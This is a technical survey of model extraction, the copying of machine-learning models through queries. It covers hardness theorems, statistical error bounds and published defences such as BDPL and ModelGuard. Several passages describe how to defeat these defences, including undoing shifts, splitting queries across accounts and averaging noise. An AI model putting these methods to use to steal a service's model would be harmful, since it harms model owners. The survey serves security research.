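Cryptographers get almost the same protection from a short program. A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_s for each secret key s, and anyone who has the key can compute f_s quickly. Without the key, a polynomial-time program that queries a function at inputs of its choice has at most a negligible advantage in telling f_s, for a random key, from a truly random function. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as the key gets longer.

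A short argument shows that such functions resist copying.

1. Suppose an efficient attacker could build copies that agreed with f_s on 60% of new random inputs, on average over the keys.
2. Run this attacker against an unknown function, which is either pseudorandom or truly random, and then compare the copy with the function at one fresh random input.
3. If the function is pseudorandom, the two agree 60% of the time.
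4. If the function is truly random, its value at a new input is a coin toss, so they agree about 50% of the time.
5. Repeating the experiment would reveal which kind of function it is, and the definition rules that out.

The conclusion has the form of a certificate because it limits every polynomial-time attacker, at every polynomial query budget, to roughly 50% fidelity on random inputs. The key is random and each attacker fails on nearly all keys, which is a stronger result than each attacker failing on some target. The argument goes back to Leslie Valiant, who used it in 1984 to show that Boolean circuits in general are unlearnable from queries if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs.

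### Decryption as a target

Valiant's theorem covers a very broad class of targets, and simpler ones might have been easier to copy. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, obtained similar results for simpler targets by hiding a decryption function inside them. (A membership query is a yes/no question about an input the learner chooses.)

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Suppose the target is the decryption function for single-bit messages. The attacker can produce labelled examples by encrypting random bits, and can query the target to decrypt a ciphertext. Predicting the target's answer to a new ciphertext would break the encryption. Some encryption systems stay secure even when the attacker can first have any ciphertexts they choose decrypted, so queries do not help against these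 targets.

The proof assumes that at least one of these problems has no efficient solution:

- deciding whether a number is a square modulo a composite number
- inverting RSA encryption
- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4

Under any of these assumptions, no polynomial-time attacker can predict every Boolean formula, or every threshold circuit of some constant depth, with at most 25% error on every input distribution. A threshold circuit resembles a simple neural network, since each gate outputs "yes" when enough of its inputs are "yes". Attackers can use queries to learn formulas in which each variable appears once, but under the same assumptions they cannot learn all formulas in which variables appear up to three times.

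Angluin and Kharitonov also show how digital signatures can make queries useless. The target answers "no" to any input that lacks a valid signature. The attacker cannot forge signatures, so queries reveal something only about inputs that already came with one. They use this to prove that queries give no real help in learning formulas in two standard forms, CNF and DNF, if there are one-way functions that polynomial-sized circuits cannot invert. Either an attacker can learn these formulas from random examples alone, provided the formulas and the input distributions are not too complex, or the attacker cannot learn them even with queries. The theorem does not establish which is true.

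### ReLU networks

Formulas and threshold circuits take bits as input, whereas the attacks on ReLU networks depend on tiny changes to real-valued inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) extended the pseudorandom-function argument to real-valued inputs.

The target network first turns each real-valued input into a bit according to its sign, so (0.7, −1.2, 0.4) becomes 101, and then computes a pseudorandom function of the bits. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, so it uses a steep ramp around zero. To stop an attacker from learning anything from inputs on the ramp, where the bits take values between 0 and 1, the network subtracts a penalty near the ramp that forces its output to zero. Anyone can then compute the network's output on a given real-valued input from its public design and a single value of the pseudorandom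 function. Measuring slopes and kinks therefore gives the attacker nothing beyond what ordinary queries to that function would.

If ReLU networks with L hidden layers can compute a pseudorandom function family, then no efficient attacker can copy every network with L + 2 hidden layers to within a mean squared error of 1/16. The theorem measures error on inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, but the attacker can query any real input. The target's output is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the theorem rules out a copy that answers only 0 or 1 and agrees with the target on 94% of inputs, because its error would be about 0.06, which is below 1/16.

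Chen and colleagues get suitable pseudorandom functions from either of two assumptions.

- *Decisional Diffie–Hellman.* In a suitable cyclic group with generator g, no efficient algorithm can tell the triple (g^a, g^b, g^(ab)) from (g^a, g^b, g^c) when a, b and c are random. This gives hard networks with six hidden layers.
- *Learning with Errors (LWE).* Take a secret list w of integers modulo m and many random lists x. No efficient algorithm can tell the values w·x + e modulo m, where each e is a small random error, from random numbers. This gives hard networks with some constant number of hidden layers.

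The two hidden layers in the paper's title refer to a different theorem, in which the attacker sees answers only at random Gaussian inputs and cannot choose queries. This theorem relies on Learning with Rounding (LWR), a variant of LWE that rounds w·x to a coarser scale instead of adding random errors. It assumes that no algorithm can distinguish the rounded values from random ones in quasi-polynomial time (which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial) when the modulus is polynomial in the length of w and the algorithm may see any polynomial number of samples. Even then, the theorem rules out only very precise copies, with a squared error below a limit that shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so it would not support a cap of, say, 80% fidelity.

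For networks with two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms, such as gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. These algorithms use averages over the data, each with some error, and never look at individual answers. One version of the proof uses parity functions, which compute whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who looks at individual answers can easily learn these particular targets by solving linear equations.

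*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even shallower networks, with one hidden layer, are hard to learn when the answers contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that continuous LWE is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell slightly noisy values of a multiple of w·x, modulo 1, from random numbers, where the inputs x are Gaussian and w is a secret direction. The attacker again sees only random examples, so the theorem does not cover one who repeats queries to average out the noise.

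### How firm the assumptions are

No one has proved any of these cryptographic assumptions. A large quantum computer would break the Diffie–Hellman, RSA and factoring assumptions, but cryptographers believe that the lattice assumptions, LWE and LWR, would withstand one.

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that these include variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE with extra algebraic structure, and that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time under a certain scaling of the parameters. The attack is wholly impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable Universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

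Chen and colleagues rely on plain LWE and LWR, which lack the extra structure. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. The hardness theorems therefore stand. Even a quasi-polynomial attack on plain LWR would not by itself undo the two-hidden-layer theorem, because its assumption can be weakened to require only that LWR resists attacks whose running time grows barely faster than every polynomial.

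All these theorems describe how an attacker's work grows, but they give no figure for a network of a particular size. Anthropic's algorithm illustrates this limit, since it is asymptotically faster than earlier ones but far slower at the key sizes people use. An owner who wanted a certificate for a million queries would need a concrete estimate of the work involved as well as a theorem about growth.

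### Constructed networks and trained ones

Every hard-to-copy network described so far was deliberately built that way, with a secret key or a hidden cell. No theorem shows that a network trained for a useful task is hard to copy in the same way.

Training limits how hard such a network can be to copy. Suppose a target with 95% accuracy came from ordinary training on a million labelled examples. Someone with a million similar examples could run the same procedure and expect a model of about the same accuracy, which by the arithmetic in the first section would agree with the target on at least 90% of inputs. No hardness assumption can rule this out, because the training run is itself an efficient learning algorithm. The owner's protection against this attacker is the cost of the data and computing. This limit doesn't apply to a pseudorandom function, because its owner computes it with a key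 rather than learning it from examples.

For networks that were not designed to be hard to copy, the closest result is a theorem by Das and others, cited by Jagielski and colleagues, about networks with random weights. It shows that statistical-query algorithms need a number of samples exponential in the depth to learn such networks. However, trained weights are not random, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the theorem does not establish how hard extraction is for other algorithms. The theorem does not cover their own attack, because that attack examines individual answers.

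Other results suggest that hard networks are exceptional, at least at small depths. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that an attacker with exact answers can efficiently recover almost every network with one hidden layer, and many with two. The exceptions with one hidden layer depend on coincidences among the weights. Adding a random number no larger than 2^−d to each weight, where d is the number of inputs, almost always removes them. With two hidden layers, the first must also have no more units than there are inputs, and the second must meet a condition that usually holds when it is about 3.5 times as wide as the first. It is an open question whether an attacker can efficiently recover networks between these and the hard ones with six hidden layers. Chen and colleagues connect this question to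 an old problem in complexity theory, finding the smallest depth at which a circuit can compute a pseudorandom function.

For language models, the evidence also points towards easier copying. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build on the observation that, for modern models, the table described in the previous section is close to low rank when it holds log-probabilities instead of probabilities. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property if the interface returns logits. How hard such a model is to copy can depend on the interface, because some models with this property encode noisy parities, which are parity functions with some answers flipped, and researchers believe these are hard to learn from samples alone.

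Ito and colleagues found that some units in trained networks almost never switch. These units are one known obstacle to exact recovery, but they protect the weights far more than the outputs.

An owner could also deliberately make a model's full output hard to copy without protecting the labels. For example, an image classifier could return the correct label together with one pseudorandom bit computed from the image with a secret key. No efficient attacker could predict that bit much better than by guessing, so a copy would match the full output on only about half of new images. But a thief would drop the bit and keep the labels. A useful hardness proof would have to show that the labels are hard to predict from the labels of other inputs, and nobody has proved this for a trained model.

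## Statistical bounds on the error of a copy when answers are perturbed

Perturbing a model's answers can limit how accurately an attacker copies it, however much computing power the attacker has. The limits come from long-standing statistical research on how accurately anyone can estimate an unknown function from n noisy observations. In extraction, the unknown function is the target model, the observations are its answers, and the owner chooses the noise. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) develop this idea in *Model Privacy*, which the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* (Series B) published in April 2026. Their bounds apply directly to the copy's error, unlike the information limits behind ModelGuard.

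### The adversary-benignity curve

Perturbing the answers harms customers as well as attackers. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, plot both effects on one graph. For a yes/no classifier, the horizontal axis is the share of customers' answers that match the unperturbed model, and the vertical axis is the copy's fidelity to that model. Each pairing of a defence with an attack gives one point, and a set of these points forms an adversary-benignity curve. On the 45-degree line, the copy is as faithful to the unperturbed model as the customers' answers are. Owners want points below the line, where the attacker loses more than the customers do.

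Flipping answers at random hurts customers more than it hurts an attacker. Xian and colleagues prove that if every answer has less than a 50% chance of being wrong, an attacker who picks the best-fitting model recovers the target exactly, given enough data. With 30% of answers flipped, customers get the model's original answer only 70% of the time, but the attacker can still build an exact copy.

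They also describe a defence that reaches the line. Suppose the owner answers at random within a region that contains 20% of inputs, so customers get wrong answers to 10% of their queries. Suppose also that the attacker is considering a rival model that disagrees with the target throughout that region and agrees with it elsewhere. Both models fit the random answers equally well, so an attacker who looks only at fit has to choose between them at random. The copy is then either perfect or wrong on 20% of inputs, so its average fidelity is 90%, the same as the service's.

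The attacker gets a perfect copy half the time, which the average does not show, so this argument cannot give a certificate with δ below one half. An attacker with any reason to think the rival model implausible would do even better.

Xian and colleagues compared this result with published experiments on a defence that randomises labels near the decision boundary. After 1,000 queries, customers got about 90% and the attacker 62%. By 20,000 queries, both figures had moved towards 80%, so the owner's early advantage came mostly from the attacker's shortage of data. In their own experiments, Xian and colleagues optimised the attacker's queries against a known set of defences. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s, almost all the points lay above the line.

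### Privacy level and utility loss

Wang and colleagues use worst-case quantities instead of individual points. The interface returns f(x) + e, where f(x) is the unperturbed model's answer and the owner's defence determines e. The utility loss U is the expected average of e² over an honest user's queries.

The privacy level is the error of the best attacker on the target that is hardest for that attacker:

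PL = inf over attackers A, sup over targets f in 𝓕, of E[(g(x) − f(x))²].

Here g is the copy that A builds from n queries, and 𝓕 is the class of functions that contains the target. The number of queries an attacker needs is the smallest n at which the privacy level falls to a chosen error.

Wang and colleagues compare defences only at equal utility loss. They measure error against the unperturbed model, which is necessary for a meaningful certificate.

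A privacy level is still weaker than a certificate, because it sets a minimum for the average error of copies rather than a maximum for the probability of a good one. For example, a theorem might show that copies of a classifier disagree with it on at least 10% of inputs on average. The theorem would still hold if an attacker made a perfect copy nine times out of ten and a copy that was always wrong the tenth time. Like other worst-case results, the bound is also proved for the model that is hardest to copy, which may not be the owner's.

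### Error rates for a smooth target

The main theorems concern a Hölder class of functions, which satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C·‖x − x′‖^α for some α between 0 and 1 and so cannot change too abruptly. When α = 1, the function's slope is at most C. Each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker's queries cover the input space fairly evenly.

Without a defence, the error comes from the gaps between queries. With n queries, a new input is typically about n^(−1/d) from the nearest one, so the target's value can differ by about n^(−α/d), which gives a squared error of about n^(−2α/d). No attacker can do better in the worst case, because the target might have a bump of height n^(−α/d) between the queries. With α = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 queries, the gaps are about 0.01 wide and the squared error is about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors here and below.

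If the owner adds independent noise with variance σ², the attacker can average the answers to the k nearest queries. This reduces the noise to σ²/k, but the neighbours are now further away, so the error from the gaps grows to (k/n)^(2α/d). The best k balances the two, which gives

(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d)).

For σ² = 0.01, the best choice in the example is k = 10, which makes each source of error about 0.001. The copy is then typically off by only 0.03, so it is more accurate than the answers customers get, which are typically off by 0.1.

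Wang and colleagues prove that no choice of queries can beat this rate. Repeating queries, for instance, is no better than spreading them out. An attacker who sends 1,000 inputs ten times each also averages ten answers, but leaves gaps that add another 0.001 to the error. When the variance of the noise is below n^(−2α/d), or 0.0001 here, the noise causes less error than the gaps between queries do.

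Correlated noise is harder to average out than independent noise. In long-range correlated noise, the correlation between the perturbations of the i-th and j-th answers shrinks slowly, like |i − j|^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1. If n = 10,000 perturbations, each with variance σ² = 0.01, are independent, their average has a variance of σ²/n = 0.000001. If they are correlated with γ = 0.25, the variance of the average is about σ²n^(−γ) = 0.001, a thousand times larger. This adds a term σ²n^(−γ) to the attacker's error, raising it to about 0.002.

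The simplest perturbation adds the same number to every answer. An attacker who uses nearest neighbours then learns the shifted function. If the shift is 0.1, the squared error stays at 0.01 however many queries they send.

| Perturbation | Error rate | Error at 10,000 queries | Queries for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−2α/d) | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Independent noise | (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d)) | 0.001 | 10,000 |
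| Long-range correlated noise | (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d)) + σ²n^(−γ) | 0.002 | about 70,000 |
| Constant shift, nearest-neighbour attacker | σ² | 0.01 | no number is enough |

At Amazon's old price, correlated noise would raise the cost of a copy with an error of 0.001 from 10 cents to $7. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that some defence is necessary, because exact answers are much more useful to an attacker than ordinary data. If labels collected elsewhere had a noise variance of 0.25, the attacker would need about 250,000 of them to match 1,000 exact answers.

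### Where correlated noise does its damage

Statisticians have long studied the extra term for correlated noise. Yang (2001), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent errors*, showed that when the inputs are random, the error rate is the worse of two quantities, one set by the size of the function class and the other by the strength of the dependence. Hall and Hart (1990), in *Nonparametric regression with long-range dependence*, had found slower rates for inputs on a fixed grid. On a grid, neighbouring inputs are also neighbours in the sequence, so their perturbations are similar and averaging does little to reduce them. Efromovich (1999), in *How to overcome the curse of long-memory errors*, showed that choosing the inputs at random avoids this slowdown.

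For a target with one input, α = 1, γ = 0.75 and noise of variance 1, the error after 10,000 queries is about 0.007 if the queries are on a grid, compared with 0.003 if they are random. Wang and colleagues note that if an attacker sends all the queries in one batch, the owner can put them at the same disadvantage as with a grid by sorting the inputs before assigning the noise. If the interface has to answer each query immediately, they say, the owner can correlate the noise only in the order the queries arrive.

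With random queries, almost all the extra error from correlated noise is in the copy's overall level. Kulik and Raimondo (2009), in *Wavelet Regression in Random Design with Heteroscedastic Dependent Errors*, show that long-range dependence does not slow estimation of the function's shape, meaning the function minus its average. Correlated noise acts like independent noise plus a small unknown shift, so an attacker who finds the shift can remove most of the extra protection.

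### A ceiling on what perturbation can achieve

Wang and colleagues also prove that no defence with utility loss U can push a nearest-neighbour attacker's error much above U. This attacker reuses the answer to the nearest query, so its copy is about as wrong as the answers themselves. The best attacker sets the privacy level, so the same ceiling applies to any class of attackers that includes this one. Up to constant factors, no defence can get below the 45-degree line, where utility loss equals privacy level.

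A thief who wants to stop paying for the service can therefore always get a copy about as good as the service. The only exception is attackers whose queries differ from those of honest users, because the theorem assumes that both draw their inputs from the same distribution. If attackers sent unusual inputs, an owner could heavily perturb the answers to those inputs with little effect on customers.

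Wang and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every answer raises the copy's error to the ceiling for nearest-neighbour attackers, and a short argument extends this to all attackers who rely only on the answers. Suppose the owner secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to add 0.1 or −0.1 to every answer. If the attacker sees the function h, the target may be h − 0.1 or h + 0.1. Both are in the Hölder class, which restricts how fast a function changes but not its overall level. If a copy differs from h by b at some input, its squared error there, averaged over the two possibilities, is b² + 0.01, so no copy can have an average squared error below 0.01.

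### Order Disguise

A defence can do far better than the ceiling against an attacker whose method is known. Wang and colleagues designed Order Disguise for a target that is a polynomial in one variable, such as a quadratic. The attacker does not know the target's degree, so they fit polynomials of many degrees and choose the one with the best score. The score rewards a close fit and penalises a high degree.

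1. The owner picks a degree k higher than the target's.
2. Using the batch of queries, the owner constructs a polynomial of degree k whose values at those inputs are small enough to respect the limit on utility loss, and adds these values to the answers.
3. The answers now lie exactly on a polynomial of degree k. If the perturbation is large enough to outweigh the penalty, the attacker chooses that degree and reproduces the polynomial.
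4. The added polynomial grows rapidly beyond the queried inputs, so the copy is much worse on some new inputs than the answers were on the old ones.

If the inputs are normally distributed, the attacker's error is at least on the order of k²U, where U is the utility loss, n is the number of queries and k = 4 ln n. For 10,000 queries, k is about 37 and the bound is roughly 1,400 times the utility loss, up to a constant. Independent noise would give an error of about U/n. In a simulation with a quadratic target and a utility loss of 0.25, the attacker copied an undefended target perfectly from 20 queries, and Order Disguise was the only one of the five conditions in which the copy's error exceeded the utility loss.

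Order Disguise only works if the owner knows the attacker's algorithm. A nearest-neighbour attacker would average the same perturbed answers without extrapolating, and the ceiling would apply again wherever the inputs cover a bounded range reasonably evenly. Wang and colleagues designed a similar defence against attackers who use regression methods that select variables. It pulls the answers towards what irrelevant variables would predict, so that the attacker selects the wrong ones. This defence also depends on the attacker using such a method.

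Using squared error also makes Order Disguise look more effective than it is. The theorem requires the attacker's queries to miss, with high probability, the extreme inputs that contribute most to the average of x^(2k). Those inputs are rare, but a polynomial of degree 37 is so large there that a few of them can account for most of the squared error. The copy may be close to the target on nearly every input a customer would send, so a large squared error does not imply low fidelity, measured as agreement within a tolerance.

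### Linear classifiers

One theorem in the framework concerns disagreement between labels, the simplest measure of fidelity. The target is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, and the attacker sends random inputs. Without a defence, the copy disagrees with the target on about 1/n of inputs. Flipping each label independently with a fixed probability below one half leaves the rate at 1/n. Shifting the boundary by a constant raises the worst-case disagreement to about U, which is now the share of answers the defence makes wrong.

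This result protects few real classifiers, although it appears to certify defences that shift the boundary. Suppose the target takes two features and answers "yes" when x₁ ≥ x₂, and the owner shifts the boundary to x₁ ≥ x₂ − 0.1. If the inputs are evenly spread, 9.5% of customers' answers are now wrong. An attacker can learn the shifted line from the labels. Under the theorem's assumptions, the attacker knows that the true line passes through the origin, so they can slide the line back without changing its slope and recover the target.

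The theorem remains true because the privacy level depends on the worst-case target. A classifier might answer "no" only in a thin wedge beside one of the axes. A small shift would turn every answer into "yes", so the attacker could not tell which axis the wedge was beside. However, a provider would have little reason to sell a classifier that answers "yes" to nearly everything.

The 1/n rate for undefended classifiers depends on the attacker querying at random, and active learners can reduce the error much faster. Wang and colleagues leave attacks and defences with sequential queries as an open problem.

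### The hate-speech experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested their ideas on a hate-speech detector based on a language model. It was trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each labelled "normal" or "toxic", and returned the probability that a new sentence was toxic. The attacker sent 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 sentences from either the same collection or a different set of offensive posts. The copy used a pretrained sentence encoder followed by a small neural network.

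The experiment compared five conditions, with ten runs of each:

- No defence.
- Random Shuffle, which sometimes swaps the probabilities of the two classes at random.
- Deceptive Perturbation, an earlier defence that makes confident answers less confident without changing the most likely class.
- Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence that replaces uncertain answers with those of a deliberately inaccurate model.
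- Misleading Shift, Wang and colleagues' own defence, which moves every answer towards whichever class is most common among the queries.

Without a defence, an attacker could make a copy with 85% accuracy using 1,000 queries. At an assumed price of one cent per query, a copy with about 90% of the detector's performance cost $10, while labelling the detector's training data at the same price would have cost over $1,000. Attackers who had only the other collection needed about $50. Random Shuffle and Deceptive Perturbation barely hindered the attacker, and Adaptive Misinformation helped little when the attacker had suitable sentences or many queries.

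Misleading Shift did much better. The copy put almost every sentence in the same class, so its F1 score fell close to zero. F1 combines the share of toxic sentences a model catches with the share of its flagged sentences that really are toxic.

The attacker in this experiment was fixed, and Misleading Shift looks easy to undo. It adds a constant δ to the log-probability of the favoured class and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If δ = 2 and the favoured class is "normal", a sentence that the detector scores as 70% likely to be toxic is returned as 24%. Customers who flag anything above 50% would miss it too. But the shift does not change how sentences rank by toxicity, so an attacker who learned the shifted probabilities could flag everything above 12%, which corresponds to 50% before the shift. A few dozen labelled sentences might be enough to find a suitable threshold.

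An attacker could even do without labels by including the same sentence in two batches, one mostly normal and one mostly toxic. The defence would shift the sentence's log-odds by δ in opposite directions, so the average of the two shifted log-odds would be the true value.

### How far the assumptions hold

The rates have unspecified constants, so an owner cannot calculate a guaranteed error for a particular service. They also become uninformative when the target has many inputs. For example, a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and with α = 1 and no defence, halving the worst-case error would take 2^392 (about 10^118) times as many queries. Yet Carlini and colleagues copied a digit classifier with 784 inputs almost exactly using about three million queries. The bound is correct for the most irregular function in the Hölder class, but a small ReLU network is far simpler.

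Correlated noise also requires the owner to treat the attacker's queries as a single sequence. If each account gets independent noise, an attacker can divide 10,000 queries among 100 accounts and reduce the extra error in the earlier example from 0.001 to about 0.00003. Giving each account its own secret shift of 0.1 or −0.1 fails even more quickly. An attacker who sends one input from ten accounts has a 99.8% chance of seeing both shifts, and the midpoint between the two different answers is then the target's true value.

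The framework describes side information, but its theorems assume the attacker has none beyond the function class. The protection from a constant shift depends almost entirely on this assumption. An attacker who knows the target's true output for a single input can query that input, calculate the shift, and subtract it from the other 10,000 answers, which reduces the error from 0.01 to the undefended 0.0001.

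Attackers are more likely to have real-world labels than true outputs of the target. Suppose they have 25 labels, each typically off by 0.1. Averaging the differences between these labels and the interface's answers estimates the shift with a squared error of 0.01/25, or 0.0004, so the copy's total error is about 0.0005. The 25 labels alone would give an error of about 0.04, about 80 times as large. If the target were consistently too high or too low, the labels would correct that as well, making the copy less faithful to the target but more accurate, which would benefit the attacker.

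An owner could make the attacker need more labels for the correction by adding a secret shift that varies across the input space, as long as it changes no faster than the model plausibly could. If the shift differed between 100 regions, the attacker would need about 25 labels in each, or 2,500 in total, to reach the same error of 0.0005. With that many labels, they could build a model with an error of about 0.002 without sending any queries. The queries would then reduce the error by a factor of about 4 instead of 80, while customers' answers would be no worse than under the constant shift.

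## Published defences that come with theorems

Researchers have given formal backing to at least six defences that change a service's answers. In each case, the quantity they bound or minimise is something other than the copy's fidelity, such as the error in reconstructing the model's original scores or the share of queries an attacker wastes. Unlike the bounds in *Model Privacy*, these results need a further argument to connect them to the copy. (CREDIT also comes with theorems, but they concern recognising a stolen copy afterwards.)

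### Noise near the decision boundary

Many attacks look for pairs of nearby inputs with different labels, because the decision boundary must run between them. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed adding noise only near the boundary. Their boundary differentially private layer sits between a yes/no classifier and its customers.

1. The owner chooses a distance Δ. All inputs closer than Δ to the boundary form a sensitive zone.
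2. For each new query, the layer moves one feature at a time up or down by Δ and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the query is in the zone. For a classifier with 109 features, this takes up to 218 extra runs of the model.
3. Inside the zone, the layer flips the label with a fixed probability below one half. Outside it, customers get the true label.
4. The layer stores its answers, so repeating a query gives the same result.

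Differential privacy is a standard way to limit what a randomised answer reveals. Here the guarantee concerns any two queries in the zone. Once the attacker has seen both noisy labels, the odds that the two true labels match must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The layer achieves this by flipping labels with probability

1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

If ε = 0.01, the flip probability is 46.5% and the odds stay between 0.99 and 1.01. An attacker therefore learns almost nothing from two noisy labels about whether the boundary runs between the two inputs.

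The guarantee that Zheng and colleagues prove covers only two answers at a time, so it does not support their conclusion that an attacker cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the zone, however many queries they send. Suppose the target has one feature between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" above 0.5, and the owner sets Δ to 0.1. An attacker sends 1,000 evenly spaced inputs. The answers are all "no" below 0.4, mixed in the zone from 0.4 to 0.6, and all "yes" above 0.6. Any two answers from the zone satisfy the theorem, but the boundary is in the middle of the zone, so the attacker can locate it to within about 0.002. The queries would cost ten cents at Amazon's old price.

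An attacker can also average over nearby inputs inside the zone, which works against any stored noise that is independent between inputs. At a flip probability of 46.5%, the majority label of 1,843 inputs on the same side of the boundary is correct with at least 99% confidence. The proof also assumes that two labels are equally likely to match or differ beforehand, but an attacker who sends two almost identical inputs already expects the labels to match.

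Even if the layer perfectly hid every label in the zone, the cap on fidelity would depend on the share of inputs in the zone, which is 20% in the example. A copy that guessed inside the zone and was right everywhere else would have 90% fidelity, while customers would get the true label about 91% of the time. Xian and colleagues therefore treat the layer as a candidate for the 45-degree line, where customers lose as much as the attacker does.

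Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on classifiers of mushrooms and census records, and measured the copy's fidelity. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that fidelity could come close to 90% when the attacker sent many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues report that a query-flooding attack later broke the layer. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes an attack that the layer cannot withstand unless it stores past answers.

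### ModelGuard and the recovery of scores

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) protects classifiers that return a score for every class. It assumes a strong attacker who knows the defence and the target's architecture and can make unlimited queries. The attacker does not have the target's training data and can otherwise learn about the target only through queries. The owner may change the scores in each answer by a total of at most ε, but must leave the top label unchanged.

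The main version, ModelGuard-S, gives many similar inputs the same answer. It keeps an ordered list of score vectors for each label. When a query arrives, ModelGuard-S returns the first vector in the list within ε of the true scores. If there is none, it adds the true scores to the end of the list and returns them.

Because ModelGuard-S returns the first match, an input's answer never changes. If it returned the nearest match instead, the answer could change as the list grew. Tang and colleagues tested the nearest-match version on a classifier of everyday objects. When the attacker repeated 50,000 queries, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the old and new answers to those queries reduced the mean error in the recovered scores from 0.300 to 0.193.

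Their theorem limits how well any method can recover the true scores. Let Y be the true scores for N queries and C classes, let Ŷ be the scores the attacker receives, and let r be any recovery function. Then

E‖r(Ŷ) − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp( (2/NC) · h(Y | Ŷ) ).

The conditional entropy h(Y | Ŷ) measures how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has the answers. The attacker's best possible guess is the average of all the true scores that could have led to those answers, and its expected squared error is the variance of the true scores around that average. For a given entropy, a bell curve has the smallest variance, so the proof uses that variance as a lower bound on the attacker's expected squared error.

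For example, suppose a yes/no classifier computes the probability of "yes", and the interface reports only which quarter of the range from 0 to 1 contains it. If the answer is "0.75 to 1" and every value in that interval is equally likely, the entropy is ln 0.25, and the bound on the squared error is 0.25²/(2πe), or 0.0037. The best guess is the midpoint, 0.875, which has an expected squared error of 0.25²/12, or 0.0052. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is therefore 0.07 for the best guess, and it cannot fall below the bound of 0.06 however much computing an attacker uses.

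For a real classifier, the formula as written gives a bound of zero. The scores for all classes add up to one, so the last score is fixed by the others and the entropy is minus infinity. The owner can fix this by leaving one class out of the formula. ModelGuard-S also returns the true scores whenever it extends a list. If the attacker can tell which answers these are, the bound is again zero unless the owner leaves those answers out too.

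A bigger difficulty is that the entropy must account for everything the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker in the example knows that the probability follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in one feature, with two unknown parameters. The attacker can find where the probability crosses 0.5 and 0.75 by repeated halving, using about 20 queries for each, and then calculate every other probability almost exactly. The 40 answers together leave almost no uncertainty, so the theorem still holds but its bound is close to zero. An owner who calculated the entropy one answer at a time would greatly overestimate the protection. Tang and colleagues use the theorem to choose a design and do not calculate the bound for their classifiers.

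### Why the top label matters

Tang and colleagues point out that any copy is a kind of recovery function, since its scores on the queried inputs are estimates of the true ones. Their theorem therefore limits how closely the copy's scores can match the target's on those inputs, but not how often the two models assign the same label.

In the example with four intervals, an attacker may be unable to recover a single probability to better than 0.06, but can always tell whether it is above or below one half. If the model is a simple threshold, 20 such labels are enough to copy its labels almost perfectly, however inaccurate the copy's scores are. Ruling out such copying would require a hardness proof that nobody has for the labels of a trained model.

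Tang and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, an error in the recovered scores makes the copy's weights differ from the target's. This result does not limit fidelity either, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

The experiments show how useful the surviving label is to an attacker. The attacker started with a network already trained on public photographs and sent up to 50,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting copies. ModelGuard-W, a simpler version of the defence, chooses the scores that should most mislead an attacker who trains on them unchanged.

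| Data the target was trained on | No defence, best attack | ModelGuard-W, answers used unchanged | ModelGuard-W, best attack | ModelGuard-S, best attack | Labels only, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (everyday objects) | 83.00% | 56.02% | 80.83% | 75.17% | 75.81% |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 71.28% | 32.14% | 67.69% | 55.56% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 65.96% | 53.09% | 62.54% | 59.74% | 61.19% |
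| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.86% | 75.06% | 85.63% | 85.36% | 86.16% |

The best attack on ModelGuard-W was the Partial Bayes attack, which Tang and colleagues designed themselves. It uses a table of a million possible score vectors and the answer the defence would give for each. The attacker replaces each answer with the average of the vectors that would have produced it. To keep the table manageable, Tang and colleagues drew the vectors from around the true scores, which a real attacker would not know. The attack removed most of ModelGuard-W's protection but had much less effect on ModelGuard-S, as one would expect from the theorem.

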